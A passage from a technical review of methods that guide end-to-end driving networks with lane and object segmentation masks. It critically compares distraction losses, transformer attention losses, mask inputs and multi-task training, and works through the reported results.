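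This correction then passes through VisualBackProp to the feature maps. Before rescaling, each bright lorry cell was the product of an early activation of 4 and a deep activation of 1. Lowering the deep activation by 0.1 reduces each of the two lorry cells by 0.4, whereas lowering one early activation by 0.1 reduces only one cell, by 0.1. The correction therefore mostly reduces the deep layer's response to the lorry, and the early layer can still detect the lorry's edges.

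The two parts of the gradient are added together at the convolutional weights. If the lorry helps to predict the recorded angles, the two parts oppose each other, and λ determines which is stronger. The fully connected layers receive only the steering part, because the heatmap doesn't depend on them. D therefore changes the features available for steering but doesn't directly change how the network uses them.

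VisualBackProp has no weights of its own to train, and Robinet found no noticeable extra computing cost.

### A fragment of the marking is enough

In the table of heatmaps, one bright cell on the marking gives a D of zero, just as highlighting the whole marking does. Robinet intended this. He considered it needlessly restrictive to make the network highlight the whole line, since a short piece often reveals the shape of the lane.

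D doesn't encourage coverage because its derivative is the same for every cell of the marking, whether the cell is bright or dark. The multiplication in VisualBackProp may even favour the bright ones. Suppose the deep activation is 3 over the near part of the marking and 0.5 over the far part. Raising the early activation by 0.1 adds 0.3 to a near cell but only 0.05 to a far one. Training would then tend to strengthen whichever part is already bright, although Robinet did not test this.

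A fragment of the marking can also be too little to steer by. The paint just ahead of the bumper shows where the car is in its lane, but not how sharply the road bends 50 metres on. A network that ignores the far part of the marking will turn too late, and the resulting steering error normally discourages this. With a very large λ, however, the reduction in D can outweigh the extra steering error. Robinet warned that a network might then concentrate its heatmap on a very small part of the marking.

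### Two hours on Luxembourg's motorways

The experiment used two hours of motorway driving, recorded over several days in varied daytime weather. A camera at the front of the car took 30 frames per second, and the car's internal data network supplied the steering angles at the same rate. The recordings include bends and motorway exits but no lane changes. Robinet cropped the sky from each frame, then shrank the remaining image.

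The masks came from LaneNet, a lane segmentation network that others had trained on a different collection of road images, TuSimple. Robinet did not retrain it for the Luxembourg recordings. He judged its masks visually accurate, but nobody had labelled the lanes in those recordings by hand, so he had no labels to check the masks against.

For the test set, Robinet set aside whole stretches of road, which made up 20 per cent of the data, or about 24 minutes. He chose them at random but kept the mix of steering angles similar to that in the training data. If he had picked individual frames at random, almost every test frame would have had a near-copy in the training set, because at 30 frames per second and motorway speed, successive frames are only about a metre apart.

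For each value of λ, he trained 20 networks for 70 passes through the data. The first network at every λ received the same batches in the same order, as did the second, and so on. He then measured squared error, which gives the most weight to large mistakes, absolute error, which counts every mistake in proportion to its size, and classification error. Classification error sorts angles into left, straight and right, and counts the frames where the network's class differs from the driver's. If "straight" means anything between −0.1 and +0.1, predicting −0.05 for a true angle of −0.20 counts as an error.

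| Measure | λ | Mean of 20 runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.3961 | 0.0228 | 0.3503 |
| | 1 | 0.3494 | 0.0218 | 0.3221 |
| | 5 | 0.3331 | 0.0228 | 0.2920 |
| | 25 | 0.4741 | 0.0339 | 0.4283 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.4431 | 0.0249 | 0.3987 |
| | 1 | 0.4111 | 0.0103 | 0.3945 |
| | 5 | 0.3966 | 0.0109 | 0.3769 |
| | 25 | 0.4956 | 0.0196 | 0.4752 |
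| Classification error | 0 | 0.1853 | 0.0097 | 0.1694 |
| | 1 | 0.1676 | 0.0061 | 0.1538 |
| | 5 | 0.1634 | 0.0067 | 0.1519 |
| | 25 | 0.1927 | 0.0117 | 0.1735 |

With λ = 5, squared error fell by 16 per cent and absolute error by 10 per cent. Classification error, the share of frames in which the network chose the wrong direction, fell by 12 per cent, from 18.5 to 16.3 per cent.

The gain is far larger than the variation between runs. For squared error it is 0.3961 − 0.3331 = 0.0630, with a standard error of

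$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0228^2}{20}+\frac{0.0228^2}{20}} \approx 0.0072$$

The gain is therefore almost nine standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.048 to 0.078. This calculation treats the runs as independent. Pairing runs that received the same batches might narrow the interval, but Robinet did not publish the individual results. On all three measures, the best of the 20 unguided networks did worse than the average network at λ = 5.

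The evidence that λ = 5 works better than λ = 1 is weaker. Their squared errors differ by 0.0163, or 2.3 standard errors, and Robinet did not tune λ on separate data.

These standard errors describe how much the result would vary if Robinet trained the networks again and tested them on the same 24 minutes of road. They don't include variation from the choice of road. If the held-out stretches happened to suit the guided networks, all 20 runs would benefit, and the standard error would be just as small. Repeating the experiment with different stretches held out would measure that variation.

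### Did the penalty make training more stable?

Robinet and his co-authors also claimed that the penalty made the networks more stable, so that repeated training runs gave more similar results. The standard deviations only partly support this. With λ = 5, the spread between runs fell by 56 per cent for absolute error and 31 per cent for classification error. For squared error, it was 0.0228 with and without the penalty, but slightly larger relative to the mean, which was lower with the penalty.

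The fall in spread for absolute error is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall for classification error is less certain, because two sets of 20 runs with the same true spread would differ that much about one time in ten. Guidance may have made the networks more consistent on ordinary frames but not on the few frames with large errors, which dominate squared error and are where a driver would most want consistency.

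### When the penalty is too strong

At λ = 25, the networks did worse than unguided ones on all three measures, and their squared error was 20 per cent higher. Robinet takes this as a sign that they had concentrated on fragments of the marking. His heatmaps do become sharper as λ rises, but he did not measure how much of the marking the heatmaps covered. Another possible explanation is that the penalty outweighed the steering error. Measuring coverage at each λ would help distinguish these explanations.

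His training curves add to the puzzle. He reports that D settled in the same range for every λ above zero, so going from 5 to 25 made the steering much worse without a lasting reduction in distraction. In his three example frames, however, D kept falling when λ rose from 5 to 10:

| Example frame | D at λ = 0, 5, 10 | Steering error at λ = 0, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.49, 0.24 | 1.17, 0.15, 0.10 |
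| B | 0.92, 0.54, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.29 |
| C | 0.91, 0.29, 0.18 | 0.98, 0.00, 0.31 |

In frames B and C, the steering got worse between λ = 5 and λ = 10 even though a larger share of the heatmap lay on the paint. D by itself is therefore a poor measure of success. The frames also overstate the method's benefit, because their steering errors fell by 0.50 to 1.02 at λ = 5, compared with an average of 0.05 over the whole test set.

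### Would any penalty have helped?

The comparison doesn't show that the guided networks did better because the masks showed where the lanes were. Provodin and colleagues raise this problem for learning with privileged information in general. In an earlier experiment that they repeated, distillation with privileged information raised a classifier's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.95 with 200 training examples, but by only one percentage point with 1,000 examples and not at all with 2,000. In other cases, they could close the gap by training the ordinary network for longer or by replacing the privileged information with a constant. They also found no gain on four real datasets from areas such as e-commerce and healthcare.

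They did not test penalties on heatmaps, so their results don't show that the distraction loss is ineffective, but they do suggest which comparisons are missing. Robinet's networks learnt from about 1.6 hours of driving, roughly a forty-fifth of what NVIDIA collected for the original PilotNet. A network trained on so little data may overfit, and almost any form of regularisation might help it. He compared the guided networks only with unguided ones, not with networks regularised in some other way.

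A useful test would be to replace each frame's mask with one from another frame, or with a single average mask. On a motorway, the lane lines appear in nearly the same place most of the time, so an average mask might work as well. If it did, the benefit would come from making the network look at that general part of the image, and the engineer would not need a segmentation network.

Tests of the same penalty on photographs are more encouraging. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with an "Energy loss", which is the negative of the share of positive heat inside the mask. This loss equals D − 1, so it has the same gradient as D for any given heatmap. They computed the heatmaps with other saliency methods, several of which use the gradient of the network's output.

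Enlarging the bounding boxes by up to 50 per cent barely changed the results with the Energy loss, but results with a penalty equivalent to full focus got steadily worse as the boxes grew. This supports Robinet's view that the lane masks need not be perfect, although a mask that is slightly too wide is a less serious error than one that misses the lane line.

Rao and colleagues also found that guidance usually lowered accuracy somewhat when the test images resembled the training images. Misleading background cues still help on such images, so a network that stops using them loses accuracy. The benefit was clearer on a bird dataset whose training images all showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. For waterbirds on land, the Energy loss raised accuracy from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent.

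By that pattern, steering should improve most on roads that look different from the training roads. Robinet's test stretches were new to the network, which may be why its steering improved at all, but they were on motorways in the same country and were recorded in the same campaign as the training data. He has no results for city streets, night driving or unmarked roads. His group released RoboBus, eight hours of recordings from a bus route across the Luxembourg-France border, but he doesn't use it in the thesis to test the distraction loss.

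### From recorded frames to the road

None of the 80 networks drove a car on the road or in a simulator, so all the results are open-loop. Robinet argues that his measures include the best predictors of real driving, but the study he relies on compared them with driving in the CARLA simulator. He left road tests and larger datasets to future work.

Few, if any, other researchers appear to have adopted the method. The University of Luxembourg's record of the 2020 paper lists three Scopus citations, all self-citations. In later, closely related work on attention guidance, Porres and colleagues left lane markings out of their mask because they considered the markings too thin.

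*SUPER-AD* (2025) uses lane segmentation for a different penalty. Its planner learns to identify the points on the path where the human driver was following the lane. At those points, the loss penalises the distance between the planned path and the nearest centreline pixel in a segmented view from above. Turns and lane changes are exempt. To reduce this penalty, the planner has to move its path closer to the centre of the lane, whereas a steering network can reduce D by changing its feature maps without steering any better.

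## How is a transformer's attention trained to match a mask, and is that better than feeding the mask in?

Robinet's distraction loss needs a saliency map, computed from the network's feature maps during training. A transformer already computes attention weights, so a loss can act on them directly. Porres and colleagues tested this on CIL++, a driving network that runs in the CARLA simulator.

### CIL++: three cameras and 300 patches

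Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning*, introduced CIL++ as a network that learns from recorded driving alone, without labelled images. It receives pictures from three forward-facing cameras, the car's speed, and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". Each camera covers 60 degrees, so together they cover 180. The network then works as follows:

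1. ResNet34, a convolutional network pre-trained on photographs, reduces each image of 300 by 300 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell.
2. Each cell becomes a token, the unit that a transformer works with. The three cameras give 300 tokens. The network adds a learned code for the token's position to each one, along with the speed and the command.
3. The tokens pass through four transformer layers. In each layer, every token collects information from all 300 tokens in proportion to its attention weights. Four "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights.
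4. The network averages the 300 tokens that come out. Three fully connected layers convert the average into a steering angle and an acceleration, both between −1 and +1. A negative acceleration means braking.

The training loss is half the absolute error in steering plus half the absolute error in acceleration. If CIL++ predicts −0.05 in the bend where the human steered −0.20, and gets the acceleration right, the loss is 0.075.

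The wide view helps prevent a form of causal confusion. If a red light is outside the picture, the recording shows a car stopping for no visible reason. In moderate traffic, CIL++ completed every test drive with a 180-degree view but only 52 per cent with a 100-degree view. The narrow version also used a single camera with a differently shaped image, so the angle may not be the only cause of the gap.

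When Xiao and colleagues removed the attention layers from CIL++ and just stacked the features from its three cameras, its success rate in busy traffic fell from 88 to 70 per cent. They also published a saliency map of CIL++ braking at an intersection, in which the pedestrians, a traffic light and the edge of the road stood out. That map was probably not typical, since Porres and colleagues later found the network's maps unreadable.

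### Turning the mask into a target

The CARLA simulator can output the class and distance of every pixel. Porres and colleagues used both to build a mask for each camera, marking vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. They treated the lane markings differently only in a later test with artificial noise, because the lines are so thin.

The training target, M, is a list of 300 values made by shrinking each mask to the 10 by 10 token grid, joining the three grids, and dividing each value by the total so that the list sums to one. M is compared with A, the network's attention in the last transformer layer, averaged over the heads and over the tokens that receive information. A also has one value for each of the 300 tokens, and these sum to one.

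The attention loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$L_{\text{att}} = D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,A) = \sum_i M_i \ln\frac{M_i}{A_i}$$

Tokens outside the mask have M = 0 and add nothing to the sum directly, but attention on them still affects it by leaving less for the tokens inside the mask. If M and A were swapped, the loss would be infinite whenever any attention fell outside the mask.

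Suppose the bend had only four tokens, for the lane marking, the lorry, some trees and the sky. The marking fills 20 per cent of its patch and the lorry 60 per cent of its own. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives a target of 0.25 for the marking, 0.75 for the lorry and zero for the rest. The loss for five possible attention patterns is:

| Attention pattern | Marking | Lorry | Trees | Sky | Loss |
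|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Mostly inside the mask | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Equal to the target | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly all on the lorry | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Nearly all on the marking | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.90 |

For the second pattern, the sum is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.60) = ln 1.25 = 0.22. Both of the last two patterns put 98 per cent of the attention inside the mask, so a distraction loss would be only 0.02 for each. The attention loss is much higher because it requires the network to cover everything in the mask, in the right proportions.

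Each target is proportional to the area the object covers in its patch. The lorry fills three times as much of its patch as the marking does, so its target is three times as large, even if the driver is steering by the marking. A distant red light gets a very small target because it covers so little area.

### What the loss changes inside the network

A transformer computes attention weights by applying a function called softmax to a list of scores, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. If A came from a single softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score s of token j would be

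$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{att}}}{\partial s_j} = A_j - M_j$$

For the even pattern, the gradient is zero for the marking, −0.5 for the lorry, and +0.25 each for the trees and the sky. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the lorry's score, lowers the scores of the trees and the sky, and leaves the marking's score unchanged for now. The real calculation also averages over heads and receiving tokens, but it pushes the scores in similar directions.

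The last layer is a sensible place for the loss because CIL++ averages its tokens straight afterwards. If token i gives token j a weight of $A_{ij}$, and $v_j$ is the information that token j supplies, then within each head the average over all tokens is

$$\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,v_j = \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{300}\sum_i A_{ij}\Big)\,v_j$$

The expression in brackets is the average attention that token j receives. The loss therefore acts on each token's share in the output of the last attention step.

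Even when the attention matches the mask, information from the rest of the image can still get through. A standard transformer layer has a bypass that carries each token forward regardless of its attention weight. And by the fourth layer, the first three have mixed the tokens, so the lorry's token may contain information about the trees.

Porres and colleagues add the attention loss to the driving loss with a weight of 10. The weighted attention loss is then about 8.2 for the even pattern, compared with a driving loss of 0.075 for the error in the bend. Robinet found that his penalty did harm when he made it too strong. Ten was the highest weight Porres and colleagues tried, and their results don't show at what weight the attention loss would start to do harm, or whether a weight above 10 would have worked better.

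### Results in CARLA

For the main experiments, Porres and colleagues trained CIL++ on up to 14 hours of driving in Town01, one of CARLA's virtual towns, and tested it in Town02 in weather absent from the training data. A larger experiment used 55 hours of driving from several towns with multi-lane roads and tested the network in Town05. The ± values in the table are standard deviations over three seeds.

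| Training data and test town | Measure | CIL++ | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, Town02 | Success rate (%) | 16 | 65 |
| 14 hours, Town02 | Success rate (%) | 41.33 ± 8.08 | 79.33 ± 13.01 |
| | Driving score | 60.45 ± 4.60 | 85.67 ± 7.84 |
| | Route completion (%) | 73.03 ± 4.18 | 91.13 ± 6.21 |
| | Infraction score | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| 55 hours, Town05 | Success rate (%) | 70.00 ± 5.00 | 73.33 ± 5.77 |
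| | Driving score | 36.46 ± 4.03 | 58.23 ± 4.71 |
| | Route completion (%) | 79.69 ± 3.84 | 82.88 ± 1.28 |
| | Infraction score | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |

These are closed-loop results, which Robinet's experiment lacked. The guided network trained on four hours of data reached its destination more often than the unguided one trained on 14 hours. Porres and colleagues estimate that a guided network needs about a quarter of the data to drive equally well.

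With 55 hours, the guided network arrived only slightly more often but committed fewer or less serious infractions. Nearly all of the gain in driving score comes from the infraction score, since route completion rose by only three points. Under version 1.0 of CARLA's rules, running two red lights on a route gives an infraction score of 0.49 and running one gives 0.70, so the average improvement is about the same as running one red light per route instead of two. The success rate does not reflect this change because it counts only arrivals.

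### A weak starting point

The unguided CIL++ in these experiments drove much worse than the original. Xiao and colleagues trained the original on 15 hours of data from Town01 and reported 83 per cent success in busy traffic in Town02. With 14 hours of data, Porres and colleagues got 41.33 per cent without guidance and slightly below 83 per cent with it. In Town05, the original had a driving score of 68 after training on 25 hours of data, and neither of Porres and colleagues' networks matched that with 55 hours.

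| Network | Success rate, Town02 (%) | Driving score, Town05 |
|---|---|---|
| CIL++, as first published | 83 (15 hours) | 68 (25 hours) |
| CIL++, retrained in 2024 | 41.33 (14 hours) | 36.46 (55 hours) |
| CIL++ with attention loss | 79.33 (14 hours) | 58.23 (55 hours) |

The figures may not be directly comparable. Neither publication shows that the two groups used the same traffic, routes and recordings. One extra hour of training data is unlikely to double the success rate. Both groups used CARLA 0.9.13, and Porres and colleagues built their public code on the original CIL++ code, which makes the gap harder to explain.

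If the test conditions were harder in 2024, the comparison between guided and unguided networks still holds, because both were tested under the same conditions. But if the later training procedure or recordings were worse, guidance may have made up for a weakness that better training would also have removed. The claim about needing a quarter of the data would then apply only to that weaker procedure. Running the original trained network on the 2024 test drives would help to show which explanation is right.

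### Feeding the mask in

With 14 hours of data, Porres and colleagues also tried using the mask as an input, either by adding it to the image as a fourth channel or by multiplying the image by it, which turns everything outside the chosen classes black.

The researchers repeated the tests with masks corrupted to imitate the errors of a real segmentation network. They added Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics for clouds and terrain, and made the noise finer-grained on larger objects.

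| Method | Success (%), clean | Success (%), noisy | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.33 ± 8.08 | | 60.45 ± 4.60 | |
| Fourth channel | 42.00 ± 7.21 | 35.33 ± 7.02 | 59.29 ± 5.49 | 56.38 ± 1.32 |
| Multiplied image | 66.00 ± 9.17 | 66.00 ± 7.21 | 77.34 ± 6.93 | 76.36 ± 3.72 |
| Attention loss | 79.33 ± 13.01 | 71.33 ± 6.11 | 85.67 ± 7.84 | 80.36 ± 6.88 |

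Feeding the mask in as a fourth channel made no measurable difference. The network still had the full image, and nothing in the driving loss rewarded it for relying on the mask. The mask channel may also have been at a disadvantage because ResNet34 learnt its first filters on three-channel photographs, so the network had to learn the filters for the fourth channel from driving data alone.

Multiplying the image by the mask raised success by almost 25 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the attention loss. Multiplication adds only the information in the mask and removes buildings, trees and sky. Since supplying the same mask as a fourth channel brought no benefit, the improvement probably came from removing the background, which is a clue to why guidance works. Town02 has different surroundings from Town01, so a network that had partly learnt to steer by Town01's buildings would have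 trouble there. NVIDIA's PilotNet had a similar problem with the banners in Las Vegas.

Multiplying the image by the mask has a drawback that an average success rate may not reveal. If the segmentation network misses a pedestrian, the driving network receives a black patch in the pedestrian's place and cannot recover what was there. The mask also blacks out anything outside the chosen classes, such as a fallen branch. A network trained with the attention loss still receives the whole image and needs no mask while driving.

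### Is the attention loss better than a multiplied image?

The attention loss had 13 points more success than the multiplied image with clean masks, and five points more with noisy ones. Neither gap is large compared with the variation between test runs. With three runs for each method, the standard error of the 13-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{13.01^2}{3}+\frac{9.17^2}{3}} \approx 9.2$$

so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The five-point gap is about one. The 38-point gap between the attention loss and plain CIL++ is 4.3 standard errors, so that one isn't due to luck in the test drives.

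The gap between guidance and the multiplied image might partly be due to luck in training. The study's three seeds varied only the test drives, so each row describes one trained network. Training the same network again can give a noticeably different result. In Robinet's experiment, the best of 20 unguided networks had a squared error 12 per cent below their average, although all 20 had the same data and the same loss. The case for guidance over no guidance is stronger because, unlike the comparison with the multiplied image, it doesn't depend on one pair of networks. Guidance also raised success by 49 points with four hours of data, and the driving score by 22 with 55 hours.

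The noise test was also uneven. The input methods used masks that a small segmentation network, a U-Net, had predicted from the image, with noise added both during and after training. The attention loss used the simulator's true masks with noise added, and only during training. The input methods were therefore subject to prediction errors as well as the added noise. Even so, noise lowered the success rate by eight points with the attention loss and did not lower it with the multiplied image, although eight points is within the variation between runs.

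Part of this unevenness reflects a real advantage, since a carmaker can pay people to correct the masks for its training recordings but not the masks produced while the car is moving. If there are too many recordings to label by hand, the attention loss would also have to use predicted masks, a condition the test did not include.

Masks with random noise are also easier to learn from than masks with the errors a segmentation network is likely to make. If noise covers a different part of the lorry in each frame, the errors largely cancel out over thousands of frames. If a segmentation network always misses the far end of a lane line, the errors don't cancel out, and the attention loss would train the driving network to neglect that part of the road.

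### How much of this concerns lane markings?

The noise did not affect the lane markings, so the results show how well the method works when the outlines of cars and pedestrians are damaged, but not when shadows or worn paint leave lane lines broken or missing.

The token grid also limits how precisely the attention loss can guide the network. Each token covers 30 by 30 pixels. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a patch that size near the middle of the image is about 3.5 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres, roughly the width of a lane. At that distance, the loss can direct the network to the correct part of the road but can't separate the left-hand line from the asphalt beside it. Because of the earlier convolutional layers, each token also draws on an area of the image much larger than its own patch.

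Shrinking the mask also reduces the share of target attention that thin lines get. A line 15 centimetres wide is about four pixels across at ten metres. If the shrinking averages the pixels, a patch that such a line crosses from top to bottom gets a value of 0.13, while a patch filled by a lorry gets 1. If the markings cross ten patches and the lorry fills 20, the markings get 1.3 out of 21.3, or about 6 per cent of the target attention.

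On a busy road, this method therefore guides attention mostly towards vehicles, while on an empty road the markings and road borders make up nearly all of the target. Since the mask combined six kinds of object, the gains in CARLA can't be credited to lane segmentation in particular.

The gains may come from better features rather than from where the network attends. To match the mask, the network has to learn to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines, and Porres and colleagues note that the trained attention weights "weakly segment" these classes. The features it learns could improve its driving regardless of where it attends. This could be tested by training CIL++ to predict the 300 mask values as an auxiliary output, without training its attention to match them. If that network drove as well as the one with mask-trained attention, the better features would be the likely cause of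 the gains.

### Masks and maps as inputs on real recordings

Two earlier studies fed segmentation into driving networks using recordings from real roads. Both were open-loop.

In *Using Segmentation Masks in the ICCV 2019 Learning to Drive Challenge*, Lovjer, Yeom and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict steering angle and speed. They took the masks from another network, which NVIDIA had trained on city streets. Each of the 20 mask classes had its own input channel, which made 23 with the three colour channels. They expected the masks to remove unnecessary detail and make the road stand out.

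| Network | Squared error, speed | Squared error, steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| One image and its mask | 7.440 | 1,140.875 |
| Ten images and masks, stacked | 7.036 | 925.926 |
| Ten images and masks, in sequence | 6.115 | 1,075.497 |
| Average of the two ten-image networks | 5.312 | 901.802 |

The average of the two ten-image networks took second place overall, but every network in the table received masks, so the results can't show how much the masks contributed. Using ten frames and averaging two networks both reduced the error, and either could account for much of the ranking.

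Hecker, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Accurate and Human-Like Driving using Semantic Maps and Attention*, made the masks depend on the situation. They had 60 hours of driving in Switzerland and matched it to a commercial digital map, which lists such things as the distance to the next traffic light, the speed limit and the curvature of the road. A segmentation network gives each pixel a confidence for each of 19 classes. A second, small network reads the map data and the driving network's memory of recent frames, and outputs 19 numbers, α. Each class's mask then gets multiplied by its own weight:

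$$a = \frac{\alpha}{\max(\lVert\alpha\rVert_2,\,\epsilon)}, \qquad \text{new mask}_i = a_i \cdot \text{mask}_i$$

Here ‖α‖₂ is the length of the vector α, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If only pedestrians and traffic lights had non-zero values, say 3 and 4, the length would be 5 and the weights would be 0.6 and 0.8. Softmax would have given 0.22 and 0.60, and spread the rest over the other 17 classes. Hecker and colleagues avoided softmax because it makes classes compete for a fixed total, and several classes can matter at once.

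This lets the car give more weight to faint signs of a pedestrian when the map shows a crossing ahead. The attention loss in CIL++ has no way to do this, because its target depends only on how much of the image each object fills.

All the networks below received the front camera image and a picture of the planned route. The figures are mean squared errors, in degrees squared for steering and in (km/h)² for speed.

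| Added input | Steering, all | Speed, all | Steering, near lights or crossings | Speed, near lights or crossings | Steering, winding roads | Speed, winding roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1166 | 6.63 | 710 | 8.74 | 1334 | 2.37 |
| Map data | 1035 | 5.25 | 781 | 5.05 | 2562 | 4.57 |
| Map data and masks | 997 | 5.56 | 585 | 3.44 | 1979 | 3.25 |
| Map data and reweighted masks | 940 | 4.97 | 598 | 3.11 | 1634 | 2.32 |

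Over the whole test set, plain masks reduced the steering error by 4 per cent, and reweighting reduced it by a further 6 per cent. The typical error in steering-wheel angle fell from 32 to 31 degrees. Hecker and colleagues write that masks alone improved both steering and speed, but in their table the speed error rose from 5.25 to 5.56.

The benefit was larger near traffic lights and crossings, where plain masks cut the steering error by 25 per cent and the speed error by 32 per cent. Reweighting, which should have been most useful there, reduced the speed error a little more but made the steering slightly worse. On winding roads, the network with no map data and no masks had the lowest steering error in the table by a wide margin. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so differences of this size may be due as much to the training run as to the inputs.

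This real-road evidence supports using masks as an input more strongly than the fourth-channel result in CARLA does, but the two kinds of mask were different. Hecker and colleagues supplied 19 separate classes with a confidence for each pixel, so their network could tell a pedestrian from a lane line. The CARLA mask merged all its classes into one channel, which gave pedestrians and kerbs the same pixel value.

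### Work since 2024

Porres developed the attention loss further in his doctoral thesis, defended in December 2024. According to the Computer Vision Center's *Guiding AI Attention for Driving and Creative Generation* (2024), the thesis proposes a new loss that separates attention to moving objects from attention to traffic rules, and examines how stable driving quality is. Separating the two would address part of the problem with area, because a lorry would no longer compete with a red light for the same attention.

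Porres and colleagues had earlier suggested applying the loss to individual heads, because the average over four heads doesn't determine what any one of them does. They also suggested replacing the mask with records of where human drivers look.

No published work appears to test the attention loss on real recordings. Related work on real roads uses other methods. Mehraban and colleagues measured the saliency of steering networks on Australian highways but did not train the saliency. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a planner on annotated scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark to name an important object and point to its image patch before outputting a path. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses the same kind of divergence as the attention loss, but its target comes from a vision foundation model instead of a mask.

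A first test of the attention loss on real-road data would need no new labels, because the Luxembourg recordings that Robinet used already have predicted lane masks and steering angles. The code for the attention loss is also public. An open-loop comparison on those recordings, with several training runs for each method, would show whether the gain remains when the masks contain a real segmentation network's errors.

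## What changes when the network must predict the segmentation as well as drive?

The attention loss in CIL++ may have worked because it taught the network to recognise lanes and vehicles, regardless of where its attention fell. Multi-task training is meant to teach this recognition directly, by making the network output both a segmentation and a driving command from the same internal features. The loss has no term for the network's attention or saliency map.

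### One encoder and two heads

Researchers call the layers that produce these shared features the encoder. From the features, the driving head outputs a steering angle and the segmentation head outputs a class for every pixel. The training loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{drive}} + \lambda L_{\text{seg}}$$

Each head learns only from its own error, but the encoder's weights receive both gradients, as PilotNet's convolutional weights did with the distraction loss.

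Suppose the encoder has only two weights. The first, $w_1$, sets how strongly it responds to the lane marking in the bend, and $w_2$ sets how strongly it responds to the side of the lorry. The heads are fixed. The steering output is −0.20 × ($w_1$ + $w_2$), so it matches the human driver whenever the weights add up to one. The segmentation head outputs $w_1$ at a pixel on the marking, where the correct answer is 1, and $w_2$ at a pixel on the lorry, where the correct answer is 0. If steering is measured in units of 0.20, the squared errors are:

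$$L_{\text{drive}} = (w_1+w_2-1)^2 \qquad L_{\text{seg}} = (w_1-1)^2 + w_2^2$$

If training starts at $w_1$ = 0.2 and $w_2$ = 0.4, the gradients are:

$$\nabla L_{\text{drive}} = (-0.8,\,-0.8) \qquad \nabla L_{\text{seg}} = (-1.6,\,+0.8)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the driving loss raises both weights equally. With that loss alone, training ends at $w_1$ = 0.4 and $w_2$ = 0.6, where the steering is perfect on this frame but 60 per cent of it comes from the lorry. The segmentation loss also raises $w_1$ but lowers $w_2$. Both losses are zero at $w_1$ = 1 and $w_2$ = 0, so with any positive λ training eventually reaches that point. The mask therefore makes the network follow the marking rather than the lorry, a choice the steering labels left open.

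The outcome is worse if the mask puts lane markings and vehicles into one class, as the mask for CIL++ did. The correct answer is then 1 at both pixels, and the segmentation loss becomes $(w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2$. Driving needs the weights to add up to one, while segmentation needs them to add up to two. At $w_1$ = $w_2$ = 0.6, the driving gradient is (+0.4, +0.4) and the segmentation gradient is (−0.8, −0.8), so any small step that reduces one loss increases the other. This is gradient conflict, and the usual sign of it is a negative dot product between the two gradients. Training settles on a compromise that depends on λ:

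| λ | $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Steering (human: −0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.37 |

A real network can often keep both losses low, because its encoder has millions of weights and its driving head can learn to rescale the encoder's output. The losses are more likely to conflict when the encoder is small or the segmentation is very detailed. As with the distraction loss, a suitable λ also depends on the scale of the losses. For an image of 300 by 300 pixels, summing the pixel errors instead of averaging them makes the segmentation loss 90,000 times larger.

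### Three early designs

In *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets* (2016), Xu and colleagues trained a network called FCN-LSTM on a large collection of crowd-sourced driving videos. It combines a convolutional network that processes each frame with a memory of earlier frames. From the video and the car's previous motion, it predicts a probability for each possible next motion. The network also learned segmentation as a side task, using the labels as privileged information, meaning information available only during training. Xu and colleagues reported that this side task improved the motion predictions. They tested the network open-loop, by comparing its predictions with held-out recordings.

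The Auxiliary Task Network has a misleading name, because its driving network takes the segmentation mask as an input instead of predicting it. In *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks*, Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues (2018) trained a segmentation network on public data, fine-tuned it, and stacked its output with the camera image as input to the driving network. They also added an estimate of motion between frames, a short memory, and data such as the car's speed.

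They trained on about an hour of simulated driving in a desert and tested in a suburb and on a mountain road. In the simulator, crossing the lane boundary counted as a failure. For real driving, they used two hours of motorway recordings.

| Network | Steering error, simulator (degrees) | Failures per 10 km, suburb | Failures per 10 km, mountain | Steering error, motorway (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
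| NVIDIA's design | 2.67 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 7.34 |
| Auxiliary Task Network without segmentation | 2.26 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 6.01 |
| Full Auxiliary Task Network | 1.23 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.43 |

Removing segmentation did more harm than removing any of the other three additions. In CIL++, by contrast, a mask in a fourth channel made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that the segmentation network was trained on much more varied images than the hour of desert driving, so removing it also removed a lot of outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, although a drop in failures from 7.6 to 2.6 is large.

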